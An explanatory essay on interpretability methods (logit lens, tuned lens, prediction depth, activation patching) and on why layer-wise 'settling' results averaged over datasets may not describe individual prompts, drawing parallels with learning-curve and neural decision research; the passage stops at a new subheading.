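# Where a language model settles an answer: single prompts and dataset averages

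## What it means to say that an answer is settled at a layer

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It does this in stages called layers, usually a few dozen, each working on the output of the one before. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such a network arrives at its output, can read and alter the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They often report that a model "decides" or "commits to" its answer at a particular layer, such as layer 20 of 32. This figure is usually an average over a dataset of prompts. It may not describe what happens on any one prompt, depending on what the researchers measured, and "settled" can refer to several different measurements.

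### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

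$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The notation doesn't show that $F_\ell$ also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. One part of the layer, called attention, copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A second part, the multilayer perceptron, then transforms each token's vector separately. Whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so information can remain in the vector for many layers without being used.

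The answer comes from the last position in the prompt, because only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. After the final layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit). The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Most research on where answers settle uses questions with one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, so "the answer" is the top-scoring token at that position. For longer answers, the model runs again for each token, and each token can settle at a different layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied facts with three-token answers. In the model Pythia-6.9B, the first token emerged around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

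### Reading an unfinished answer

Since every layer adds to the same vector, one can apply the output step early and see what comes out. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

This treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. On GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave roughly the right kind of word, and by the middle of the network the eventual answer usually ranked near the top. In one exception, the test sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 got the word right, but the lens showed it only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from the prompt. nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of the information in a state.

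The method works badly on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two of them, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often just returned the input token in more than half the layers. On a third, GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others. The gap between its average word probabilities and the model's own came to 4 or 5 bits at most layers; the same measure puts a small Pythia model only 0.0068 bits from a much larger one. Part of the trouble is that different layers encode the same information differently, and $W_U$ fits only the last layer's encoding. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

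$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the readout as close as possible, over a large body of text, to the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues then checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased, one at a time, the directions in the residual stream that had the most influence on the lens. Directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89). This is good evidence that the readout reflects features the model uses, but each influence is an average over many tokens, so the result supports the lens in general more than its reading of a given prompt.

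The two lenses also measure slightly different things. The tuned lens has learned what the later layers usually do to a state and compensates for it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the plain logit lens because it studies how close a state already is to one that yields the answer directly, not what the state would become after more processing. On the same prompt, the tuned lens may show the answer several layers before the logit lens does without either being wrong.

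### Prediction depth

With a readout in hand, one can give a single prompt a single number. Its prediction depth is the first layer from which the readout's top answer equals the final answer and no longer changes. The measure comes from work on image classifiers, and Belrose and colleagues carried it over to language models. Writing $\hat{y}_\ell(x)$ for the top answer at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, in a model with $L$ layers,

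$$D(x) = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_k(x) = \hat{y}_L(x) \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}.$$

Suppose a model has eight layers and is given the prompt "Is the Colosseum in Rome? Answer yes or no." The readout's top answer is "yes" at layers 1 to 3, "no" at layers 4 and 5, and "yes" at layers 6 to 8. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the top answer stays the same through the final layer. Here it is 6, because the top answer is "no" at layer 5 and "yes" at every layer after that.

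The final answer was already ranked first at layer 1, so a researcher looking for its first appearance would have recorded layer 1. Gupta and colleagues mainly report the earliest layer at which the final token reaches a given rank. As a check, they also report the last time it crosses into that rank, and they found similar patterns both ways. For a single prompt, the first appearance can easily mislead, because an early "yes" may just be a default. When the same researchers had Pythia-6.9B label text as positive or negative, the readout favoured "positive" on average all the way to the last layer. Such a default would look like a very early decision on every prompt whose final answer was "positive".

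Prediction depth is also limited because it tracks only the top answer. A "yes" that leads narrowly from layer 6 onward gets the same depth as one that leads by a wide margin.

### Readable, stable, causal

An answer can be "settled" at a layer in three senses, which call for different experiments. It is readable if some method, such as a lens or a probe (a small classifier trained on internal states), can recover it from the state at that layer. It is stable if the readout no longer changes from that layer on. Prediction depth records this kind of settling. The answer is causal if changing the state at that layer changes the output.

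Testing the causal sense requires intervening on the model, and the standard tool is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. An experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states. Next, the experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces the state at one place with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the state at that place carried information about the landmark that the later layers used. Repeating this for every layer shows where patching changes the output.

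The size of the effect is a difference between two runs. In the version that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) sets out, the researcher first spoils the prompt, then restores one state from the unspoiled run and records

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{patched}}(r) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r),$$

where $r$ is the right answer. One can also go the other way and put a spoiled state into a good run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not mirror images. Restoring shows which states are sufficient to bring the answer back, and spoiling shows which are necessary to keep it. If the answer needs two components at once, restoring either one alone does nothing, while spoiling either one breaks it. So even the causal sense can give two different maps of the same model.

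The eight-layer model can also be tested with a probe and with patching. The probe is trained on other yes-or-no questions to predict the model's final answer from its state. The patching test replaces the state at the last position with the one from a run on "Is the Colosseum in Paris?", to which the model answers "no".

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
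| Probe's guess | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Readout's top answer | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Output after patching | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The probe gets the answer right from layer 4, the readout is stable from layer 6, and the patch changes the output only from layer 7. A patch at layer 6 fails because layer 7 still has access to the earlier token "Rome" and restores the original answer. No later layer does this. The three methods therefore give different settling layers for one run of one prompt, and all three are correct.

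Gaps like this occur in real models and are sometimes much wider. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, and trained probes to tell how expert the other speaker was. The same distinction applies here, although expertise is a trait the model has to infer rather than an answer to a question. The probes were most accurate at layer 8, at 79% compared with 25% for guessing. But adding the difference between two expertise levels to the state at layer 8 produced only 1% of the full effect on a readout at the last layer. The same kind of patch at layer 36 produced 86%. By layer 40 the probes' accuracy had fallen to nearly chance, so the layers where the trait was easy to read hardly overlapped with those where it had an effect.

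A change in the readout doesn't prove that the answer changed either. In an experiment in *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patching the attention output at layer 39 clearly pushed a lens readout towards the language of the other prompt, but switched the model's choice to the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the whole residual stream at the same layer did so in 29. The attention patch moved the scores about a seventh as far as the full patch, which was rarely enough to change the choice.

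### One prompt or many

Everything said about the invented prompt was a per-input claim, which states where the model settles its answer to one particular prompt. A population claim describes the average or the distribution of settling layers over a set of prompts. The evidence for a sentence like "The model decides at layer 20" is nearly always of the population kind, even though the sentence reads as a per-input claim that holds for every prompt. That evidence could be any of four things.

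A claim that a model settles its answers at layer 20 across a dataset may refer to the mean prediction depth or the most common one. Layer 20 may also be an onset layer, where a measure averaged over many prompts at each layer (a pooled curve) first reaches a stated threshold, or the layer where patching has the largest average effect. These layers can differ widely. Suppose ten prompts in a 32-layer model have prediction depths of 12, 14, 14, 14, 18, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 28. The mean is 20, though no prompt settles there, and the most common depth is 14. If the pooled curve is the share of prompts already settled, its onset is layer 18 with a threshold of 50% and layer 26 with a threshold of 80%. Finding the average effect of patching would require a separate experiment, and that effect need not peak at any of these layers.

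Published papers report all of these figures. Gupta and colleagues give the mean layer at which a word first appears, which is near layer 5 for words such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns and verbs. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, computed a prediction depth for every question and based their conclusion that models decide "at certain layers" partly on where the resulting distributions peak. Among causal studies, *For What Reason?* (2026) reports that patching the final token flips a Llama model's decision around layer 15. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses causal tracing, a form of patching that restores clean states in a run corrupted with noise, and averages the effect over all prompts. In GPT-J-6B, that average peaked at layers 2 to 4 when the prompt stated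 a rule as a formula or a description, and at layers 13 to 15 when it gave an instance of the rule. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts used to produce them.

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gives the plainest statement of the pooled-curve version. It ranks four answer options at every layer with the logit lens, averages the rank of the eventual answer over 100 questions, and defines the "hard decision layer" as the one where this average improves most in a single step. This is similar to an onset layer, but uses the steepest step instead of a threshold. For Qwen3-4B on a set of common-sense questions, the average rank at that layer was 1.01, so 99 of the 100 questions already had the eventual answer on top. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the hard decision layer was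 layer 18, and the average rank there was 1.97. Since ranks run from 1 to 4, an average that high means at least 33 of the 100 questions must still have had another option on top. Saying that Llama decides at layer 18 is therefore a fair summary of the averaged curve, but it is false for those questions.

An average can support a claim about each input when it reaches an extreme, such as 100%. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) took 100 pairs of harmless requests, one about the weather and one about arithmetic, and swapped the final token's state between the two. In Qwen-2.5-7B, swapping had little effect through layer 14, but swapping at layer 18 reversed the model's choice of tool in every pair. This result therefore applies to each prompt tested, though it may not hold for other prompts.

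The difference matters when choosing a layer. In the invented set of ten prompts, a monitor at layer 20, the mean, would read the model's final answer on five prompts and could read something else on the other five. Someone who wants to change the answer needs the causal sense of "settled", because the most readable layer may be the wrong place to intervene, as it was in the conversations Okamoto and Sarti studied. The order of the two layers also varies. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose layers for detection and steering separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

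## What an average over prompts can and cannot show

The ten invented prompts whose mean prediction depth was 20 included none that settled at layer 20. The arithmetic behind that example applies to any dataset. Suppose each prompt $x$ settles abruptly at a layer $L^*(x)$, so that the model shows no preference for its final answer before that layer and a complete one from there on. The pooled curve is then the share of the $N$ prompts that have settled by layer $\ell$:

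$$F(\ell) = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } L^*(x) \le \ell}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution. It never falls, and its rise at any layer is the share of prompts that settle there. The mean settling layer is the area above the curve,

$$\text{mean} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \bigl(1 - F(\ell)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and layer 0 is the state before the first one. A prompt that settles at layer 10 counts as unsettled at ten layers, 0 to 9, so it adds exactly 10 to the total before the division by $N$.

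If 50 of 100 prompts settle at layer 10 of a 32-layer model and the other 50 settle at layer 26, the unsettled share is 1 at layers 0 to 9, 0.5 at layers 10 to 25, and 0 after that. Summing the shares over all layers gives the mean settling layer, 10 + 8 = 18, but every prompt settles eight layers away from it. The whole curve shows two drops with a flat stretch between them. If all the steps are abrupt, the curve gives the full distribution of settling layers, which the mean alone does not, though it doesn't show which prompt settles at which layer.

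Real distributions can also have two clusters. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the layer at which the correct next token first became a tuned lens's top prediction, for a 12-layer model and 204,800 tokens of text. Of the tokens that became the top prediction at any layer, a fifth did so by the first layer (such as "Lincoln" after "Abraham") and 38% did so at layers 8 to 10. The mean works out to 6.6, but only 16% of these tokens first reached the top at layers 6 and 7.

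The same data show why the formula works only if answers stay settled. The correct token ranked first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but at the last layer for only 39%, so it lost first place for at least 8% of tokens. An accuracy curve records gains minus losses. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found a larger net loss when they gave Llama-3.1-8B graduate-level questions from the benchmark SuperGPQA. Accuracy fell from 41% at the "hard decision layer", where the model has supposedly decided, to 32% at the end, so at least nine of the 100 questions went from right to wrong after that layer.

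### Steps and ramps

A pooled curve cannot show whether individual prompts settle abruptly. Suppose ten prompts settle abruptly at each layer from 10 to 26, for 170 prompts in all. The pooled curve climbs in a straight line, by 1/17 per layer, from 0 at layer 9 to 1 at layer 26. The curve would be identical if all 170 prompts behaved alike, with each prompt's score for the final answer climbing by 1/17 per layer over the same stretch. The area above the curve is 18 in both cases, but it is the mean settling layer only in the first, because the gradual prompts have no layer at which they abruptly settle.

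We can distinguish the two cases by the variance of their scores across prompts. At layer 18, the midpoint, 90 of the stepping prompts score 1 and the other 80 score 0. A score that is always 0 or 1 has variance $F(1-F)$, here 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.25. The ramping prompts all score 0.53, so their variance is 0. These are the two extremes, since scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ have a variance of at most $m(1-m)$, and they reach it only if every score is 0 or 1.

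Intermediate variances are harder to interpret. If each prompt's score rises over four layers, and the midpoints of these ramps are spread evenly across sixteen layers, the variance of the scores at the middle layer is about 0.21. That is close to the value for steps, even though no prompt's score rises in a single step. A histogram of the scores at that layer is more informative than the variance alone, because a quarter of the prompts would score between 0 and 1, whereas with steps none would.

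Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report standard deviations along with their average ranks, so one can try a version of this test on their results. With Llama on MMLU-Pro, the eventual answer's average rank improved from 2.72 to 1.97 at the hard decision layer, but the standard deviation hardly fell, from 1.11 to 1.05. Four options in random order would give a standard deviation of 1.12. If every question had moved its eventual answer up to second place, the standard deviation would have been near zero. If about 35 of the 100 questions had settled and the rest had stayed in random order, the average rank would have been 1.97 and the standard deviation about 1.15. The measured 1.05 is much closer to 1.15 than to zero, so the improvement probably came from a minority of questions that settled, rather than from a similar gain on every question.

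The test needs a graded score. If researchers record only whether the readout's top answer matches the final one, every prompt's curve consists of zeros and ones, and the variance is $F(1-F)$ however gradually the underlying state changes. Prediction depth also cannot be evidence that the change was sudden, because it assigns every prompt a single layer by definition.

Even with a graded score, the result depends on the scale. Suppose a question has two options, and the gap between the logit of the final answer and that of its rival grows by 1 per layer, from −8 at layer 10 to +8 at layer 26. The probability of the final answer is

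$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{gap}}},$$

which is 12% at layer 16 and 88% at layer 20. The same run of the same prompt is a straight ramp in logits and close to a step in probabilities. A claim that a model settles "abruptly" should therefore say on which scale.

Averaging over prompts can make abrupt changes look gradual, but not the reverse. If the share of prompts that pass a yes-or-no test jumps by 39 percentage points in one layer, at least 39% of the prompts changed at that layer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) reports a jump of this size in Llama-3.1-8B, from 32% to 71%. A steep average curve is therefore some evidence of how individual prompts behave, while a shallow one is compatible with almost any behavior.

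### Peaks and opposite effects

Patching or steering can have its largest average effect at a layer where the effect doesn't peak on any single prompt. Here are invented effects for ten prompts, with no effect at the layers not shown.

| Prompts | Layer 8 | Layer 20 | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three prompts | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Three prompts | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
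| Average of all ten | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.3 |

The average curve peaks at layer 22. The most common individual peak is layer 8, and the mean of the individual peaks is 16.4. Layer 22 has the highest average because it is the second-best layer for six prompts. It is the right choice if an engineer must use one layer for every prompt, but none of the ten prompts is most sensitive there.

An average over prompts can hide effects that have opposite signs. If patching at layer 20 raises the probability of "yes" by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average effect is zero, and a map of average effects would show nothing at a layer that matters on every prompt. In *BeliefScope*, a study of how far users can push a model towards a conclusion without giving it new facts, Guo and Cui (2026) avoid this problem by reporting both the signed average change and a measure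 of change in either direction. They need both when they try to make models more resistant, because telling a model to ignore pressure can lower the signed average either by stopping the model from reacting or by making it move the other way.

Opposite effects can also cancel out when results are averaged over models. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Han, Huynh and colleagues had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this leaves the game the same, but the models' cooperation rates changed, often in opposite directions, and the average over the five did not describe any of them.

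Noise makes the average absolute change positive even where there is no effect. If the true change is zero and the measurement error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average absolute change is still about 0.08. A layer's absolute effect is therefore meaningful only when compared with a control, such as a patch from an irrelevant prompt.

### Noise in results for single prompts

Giving every prompt its own layer avoids these problems, but that layer can depend on how the experiment is set up. A model's computation on a fixed prompt is essentially repeatable, but the researcher has to choose a wording, an order for the answer options, and a second prompt to patch from, and causal tracing adds random noise. Each of these can shift the result at each layer.

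Suppose that, on one prompt, an intervention has a true effect of 0.50 at all 32 layers, and each measurement has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.10. A researcher who reports the layer with the highest measured effect will report 0.71 on average, because the largest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. New measurements of that layer will average 0.50.

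The choice of layer is just as unreliable. Every layer is equally likely to rank first, so over many such prompts the "best layers" would range across the whole network, with a standard deviation of about nine layers. Although no prompt has a best layer, this spread would look like strong evidence that each prompt has its own.

In practice the problem is usually milder, because one layer often changes the residual stream only a little, so errors at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated. If the 32 measurements behave like eight independent ones, the best looks 1.4 standard deviations too good instead of two. Averaging over prompts helps much more. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the error at each layer falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the peak of the averaged curve is too high by only about 0.02. This peak may not describe any single prompt, but it is far more stable than a per-prompt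 peak. Methods that pick a steering layer for each input therefore need to show that the picked layer still does best on measurements that weren't used to pick it.

Fresh measurements correct the exaggerated effect. To find out whether the layer belongs to the question at all, one can ask each question in several wordings and compare the variance between questions with the variance within them. Here are two invented sets of settling layers, for three questions in four wordings each:

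| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 11, 12, 12, 13 | 17, 18, 18, 19 | 23, 24, 24, 25 |
| Set 1, mean | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Set 2 | 11, 12, 18, 19 | 12, 13, 23, 24 | 17, 18, 24, 25 |
| Set 2, mean | 15 | 18 | 21 |

Both sets contain the same twelve numbers, so the pooled curves are identical and both means are 18. In set 2 the questions still seem to differ, with means from 15 to 21, but some of that difference is left over from the wordings. With $k$ wordings per question, the estimate that removes it is

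$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \text{variance of the question means} - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{k}.$$

In set 1 the question means have a variance of 36 and the variance within questions is 0.67, so the estimated variance between questions is 36 − 0.17 = 35.8. That is 98% of the total variance (35.8 out of 35.8 + 0.67). In set 2 the question means have a variance of 9 and the variance within questions is 24.7, so the estimate is 9 − 6.2 = 2.8, or 10% of the total. The statement "the model settles question A at layer 12" is correct to within a layer in set 1. In set 2, a similar statement about question A would not hold if the question were reworded. A real study would need far more than three questions, because estimates from so few are very imprecise.

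A reworded question is a different input, and the model may really settle it at a different layer, so variance within a question isn't all measurement error. A claim about one exact string can therefore be true and reproducible, yet fail if someone adds "please". Which kind of variance counts as noise depends on whether the claim is about the string or the question. Repeated runs also shouldn't count as new evidence. Guo and Cui ran each of their 36 scenarios several times under each condition, but calculated their uncertainty by resampling scenarios, since three runs of one scenario provide little information about the next.

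### Learning curves and firing rates

Psychologists faced the same problem when studying how animals learn. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research, early researchers disagreed about whether animals improve by trial and error or by testing hypotheses. In the 1930s one of them, Krechevsky, insisted that only the study of individual animals could give valid information about behaviour. Most of the field moved to group averages anyway, and came to see learning as slow and gradual.

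In 1956 the psychologist William Estes stated the objection in general form. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn to sort objects by a rule, summarises his point. Infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally cannot establish the form of individual learning. Each learner may discover the rule suddenly, but at different times, and the group average then climbs smoothly as the share who know it grows. That average corresponds to the pooled curve $F$, with practice trials in place of layers.

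Experiments on honeybees show how much a group curve can differ from individual learning. Bees learn to extend their tongues to a scent that comes with sugar, and the group curve suggested that they need at least three trials to reach their final level. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* found that most of the bees that ever responded did so by the second trial, after a single pairing of scent and sugar. The group curve mixed how many bees ever learned, when they first responded, and how reliably they kept responding. A pooled curve of language-model answers mixes the same things when some answers never reach the top and others reach it and fall back. Researchers can easily repeat the mistake, so *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn lists through repetition, points out that gradual improvement in aggregated data does not guarantee gradual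 learning in any individual.

Neuroscientists tried to settle the question for single trials, which was much harder than pointing out the problem. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their overall direction with an eye movement. Averaged over trials, the firing rates of many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a brain area that helps plan eye movements, ramp gradually up or down before the choice. Most researchers thought the ramp showed the brain adding up evidence. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) asked whether it could instead be an average of sudden jumps that happen at different times on different trials.

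Latimer and colleagues fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to the individual trials of 40 neurons, and the stepping model did better for 31. Both models reproduced the average firing rate acceptably, explaining 78% (ramps) and 94% (steps) of its variation over time. As in the arithmetic above, the spread distinguished them better. The stepping model explained 40% of the variation in the variance across trials, while the ramping model predicted it worse than a constant would have. When the trials were lined up by their estimated step times, the averages showed clean jumps, but Latimer and colleagues acknowledged that this alone did not rule out ramps. The same caution applies to prompts lined up by prediction depth, since the readout's top answer changes at that layer by definition.

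Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* that the ramping model was a poor version of its theory, because ramps had to start at a fixed time while steps could occur at any time. The monkeys probably used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of evidence from trials lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a real ramp could have started at many different moments. The critics also cited experiments in which the monkey responds as soon as it has decided. If the neurons jumped at the end of the decision, lining up the trials by the response should have revealed the jump, but it didn't.

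Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a more technical fault. When evidence went against a neuron's preferred choice, the firing rate in the ramping model could fall almost to zero, whereas real neurons level off at around 10 spikes per second. When they simulated purely gradual activity, the original method correctly favoured ramps in 31 of 32 datasets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to this kind of activity, the method strongly favoured steps. Latimer, Huk and Pillow replied in *No cause for pause*, where they tested a ramping model with such a baseline and found that each model now fitted roughly half the neurons better. The original preference for steps had therefore depended on how flexible the ramping model was. A study of language models that compared steps at any layer with ramps over one fixed range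 of layers would have the same bias towards steps.

Better recordings eventually helped more than better statistics to show what happens on single trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined them into one signal per trial. These signals wandered and drifted apart, with variances and correlations over time close to those of a gradual, noisy accumulation of evidence. This is strong evidence for ramps in LIP as a population, although individual neurons might still differ. In other brain areas, similar averages may come from different single-trial activity. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compared LIP with the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps trigger eye movements, and found similar trial averages but different dynamics on single trials.

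There is good evidence for sudden changes in other brain areas. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded from the frontal cortex and striatum of 12 rats that had to judge whether more clicks came from the left or the right. They used the neural activity to estimate when the rat committed to a choice. They could detect this moment in about 35% of trials, and its timing varied widely. They checked the estimate against behaviour by lining the trials up by the moment of commitment. Clicks before that moment influenced the rat's choice, and the influence of later clicks dropped abruptly to zero. The drop became a smooth decline when they lined the trials up by the start of the sound instead.

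Researchers who study language models can record every number at every layer, so they don't have to infer a hidden firing rate from scattered spikes. They can also use the same check as Luo and colleagues. If a model has settled its answer to a prompt at layer 20 in the causal sense, replacing the states of the earlier tokens after layer 20 should no longer change the output.

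## Reading each answer layer by layer

Prediction depth gives each prompt its own settling layer, and the first results with it came from networks that classify images.

### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth to measure how hard a single image is for a network. They saved the state of every training image after each layer. For another image, they found the 30 training images with the closest states at a given layer and took a vote among their labels. An image's prediction depth is the first layer where this vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer.

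They tried this on three kinds of network and four datasets. The mean depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, followed by house numbers, ten kinds of object, and 100 kinds of object. Images whose answers settled at the very start were mostly typical members of their class, while those whose answers settled at the very end were mislabelled or confusing. An image's depth was also similar in networks trained from different random starting points, so it depends on more than chance in a single training run. Networks were more likely to label images with low depths correctly, and separately trained networks agreed on them more often.

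But early settling didn't guarantee a right answer. One group of images settled early and nearly always on the wrong label, because they looked like another class. In a different group, the full network got only 25% right, while the vote at layer 4 got 98%. These were the 100 most extreme images of their kind. Baldock and colleagues found them partly by measuring how early each image settled after the network had trained on that image and its label, so one couldn't pick out such images in a new, unlabelled batch.

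Many of these results use an image's mean depth over 25 or 250 trained networks, which removes noise. Someone studying one large language model can't average this way because there is only one trained copy.

### Right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues asked whether language models settle on an answer at a later layer when they are unsure. They ran five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. At each layer they applied a tuned lens, kept only the scores of the answer letters, and turned these into probabilities. They treated wrong answers as uncertain, reasoning that a model lacks the knowledge if it picks a wrong option when the right one is listed.

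They then averaged the probability of the model's final letter over the questions it got right, and separately over those it got wrong. The two curves nearly coincide, rising sharply at the same layers, though the curve for wrong answers then stays somewhat lower. The distributions of prediction depth also peak at the same layers.

Within most datasets, though, wrong answers settled later. Kim and colleagues write that 97% of the correlations between being wrong and prediction depth are positive and that 80% are below 0.3. Their table, which covers five models and 17 versions of the datasets, gives slightly different shares. Of its 85 correlations, 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.3. The median is 0.25.

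Both findings can be true because two distributions can have the same peak and different tails. Here is an invented example with 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

| | Settled at layer 20 | Settled at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 65 | 35 |

Right and wrong answers both settle most often at layer 20, and both average curves jump there. The curve for wrong answers is lower between layers 20 and 28 because more of them have yet to settle. The mean settling depth is layer 20.8 for right answers and 22.8 for wrong ones, and the correlation between being wrong and settling late is 0.30.

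A correlation of this size provides little information about most single prompts. Of the 155 answers that settled at layer 20, 42% are wrong, compared with 50% of all answers, so knowing that an answer settled at this usual layer only slightly changes the probability that it is wrong. Late settling is more informative, since 35 of the 45 late answers (78%) are wrong. Even so, most wrong answers settled at layer 20. How informative each settling layer is depends on the shape of the distribution, but a correlation of 0.3 always means that being right or wrong accounts for only 9% of the variance in prediction depth.

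The standard errors in the table are mostly between 0.01 and 0.02, because each correlation was computed from thousands of questions. Wrong answers therefore almost certainly settle later on average in most of these datasets, but the relation varies from one dataset to the next. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, late settling went with errors on science questions from SciQ (a correlation of 0.48) but with correct answers on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ (−0.17).

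Kim and colleagues also found that the gap in depth between wrong and right answers tended to be larger on datasets where a model did well. They suggest that more capable models may adapt their depth more. The trend was significant in only two of the five models, and the larger models didn't show it, so I would not rely on it much.

### A jump at one layer

Rana used open questions instead of lettered options, and read the states without a lens. The 2,256 questions, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?", have 62 possible answers, which are countries, cities, languages and sports. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the states at the last prompt position over the questions to which the model gave that answer, rightly or wrongly. This average is the answer's centroid. A new question counts as readable at a layer if its state there is closer to the centroid of the model's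 eventual answer than to that of any other answer of the same kind.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer was readable for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15, and the share later peaked at 94%. The other three models had similar jumps, at layer 20 of 28, layer 26 of 42 and layer 10 of 16. When Rana shuffled the answers among the questions, the share fell to between 6% and 8%.

If a question stayed readable once it had become so, we could sort Llama's questions into four groups:

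| When the answer becomes readable | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Before layer 15 | 32% |
| At layer 15 | 39% |
| After layer 15 | 23% |
| Not by the peak | 6% |

Layer 15 would then be the right layer for about two questions in five. Some questions probably did become unreadable again, so more than 39% may have become readable at layer 15 while others became unreadable. That share could be at most 68%, the share that was unreadable just before. Earlier layers show signs of such reversals. Across the models, readability before the jump ranged from 20% to 55% and did not grow towards it. In the layer just before the jump it was at most 35%, so at least one model must have lost questions it had gained.

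Rana calls the layer of the jump the onset layer. The paper defines it on the pooled curve, as the first layer at which readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak. It describes this layer as a depth for "a whole population of questions" and reports no onset for individual questions. The same data would also give an onset for each question, defined as the first layer from which the nearest centroid is always that of the question's final answer.

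Even the pooled jump depends on the kind of question. It was 41 to 52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages, but only 7 to 19 for sports. Rana can't tell whether this is because sports aren't names or because the set was small, with at most ten answers, all from one type of question.

The states also move less suddenly than the share of readable questions rises. Being closest to a centroid is a yes-or-no test, which a state can pass by moving slightly. Rana also measured how tightly questions cluster around their own centroids relative to the distance between centroids. This ratio rose fastest around the onset but kept rising for about ten more layers.

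#### Moving states between centroids

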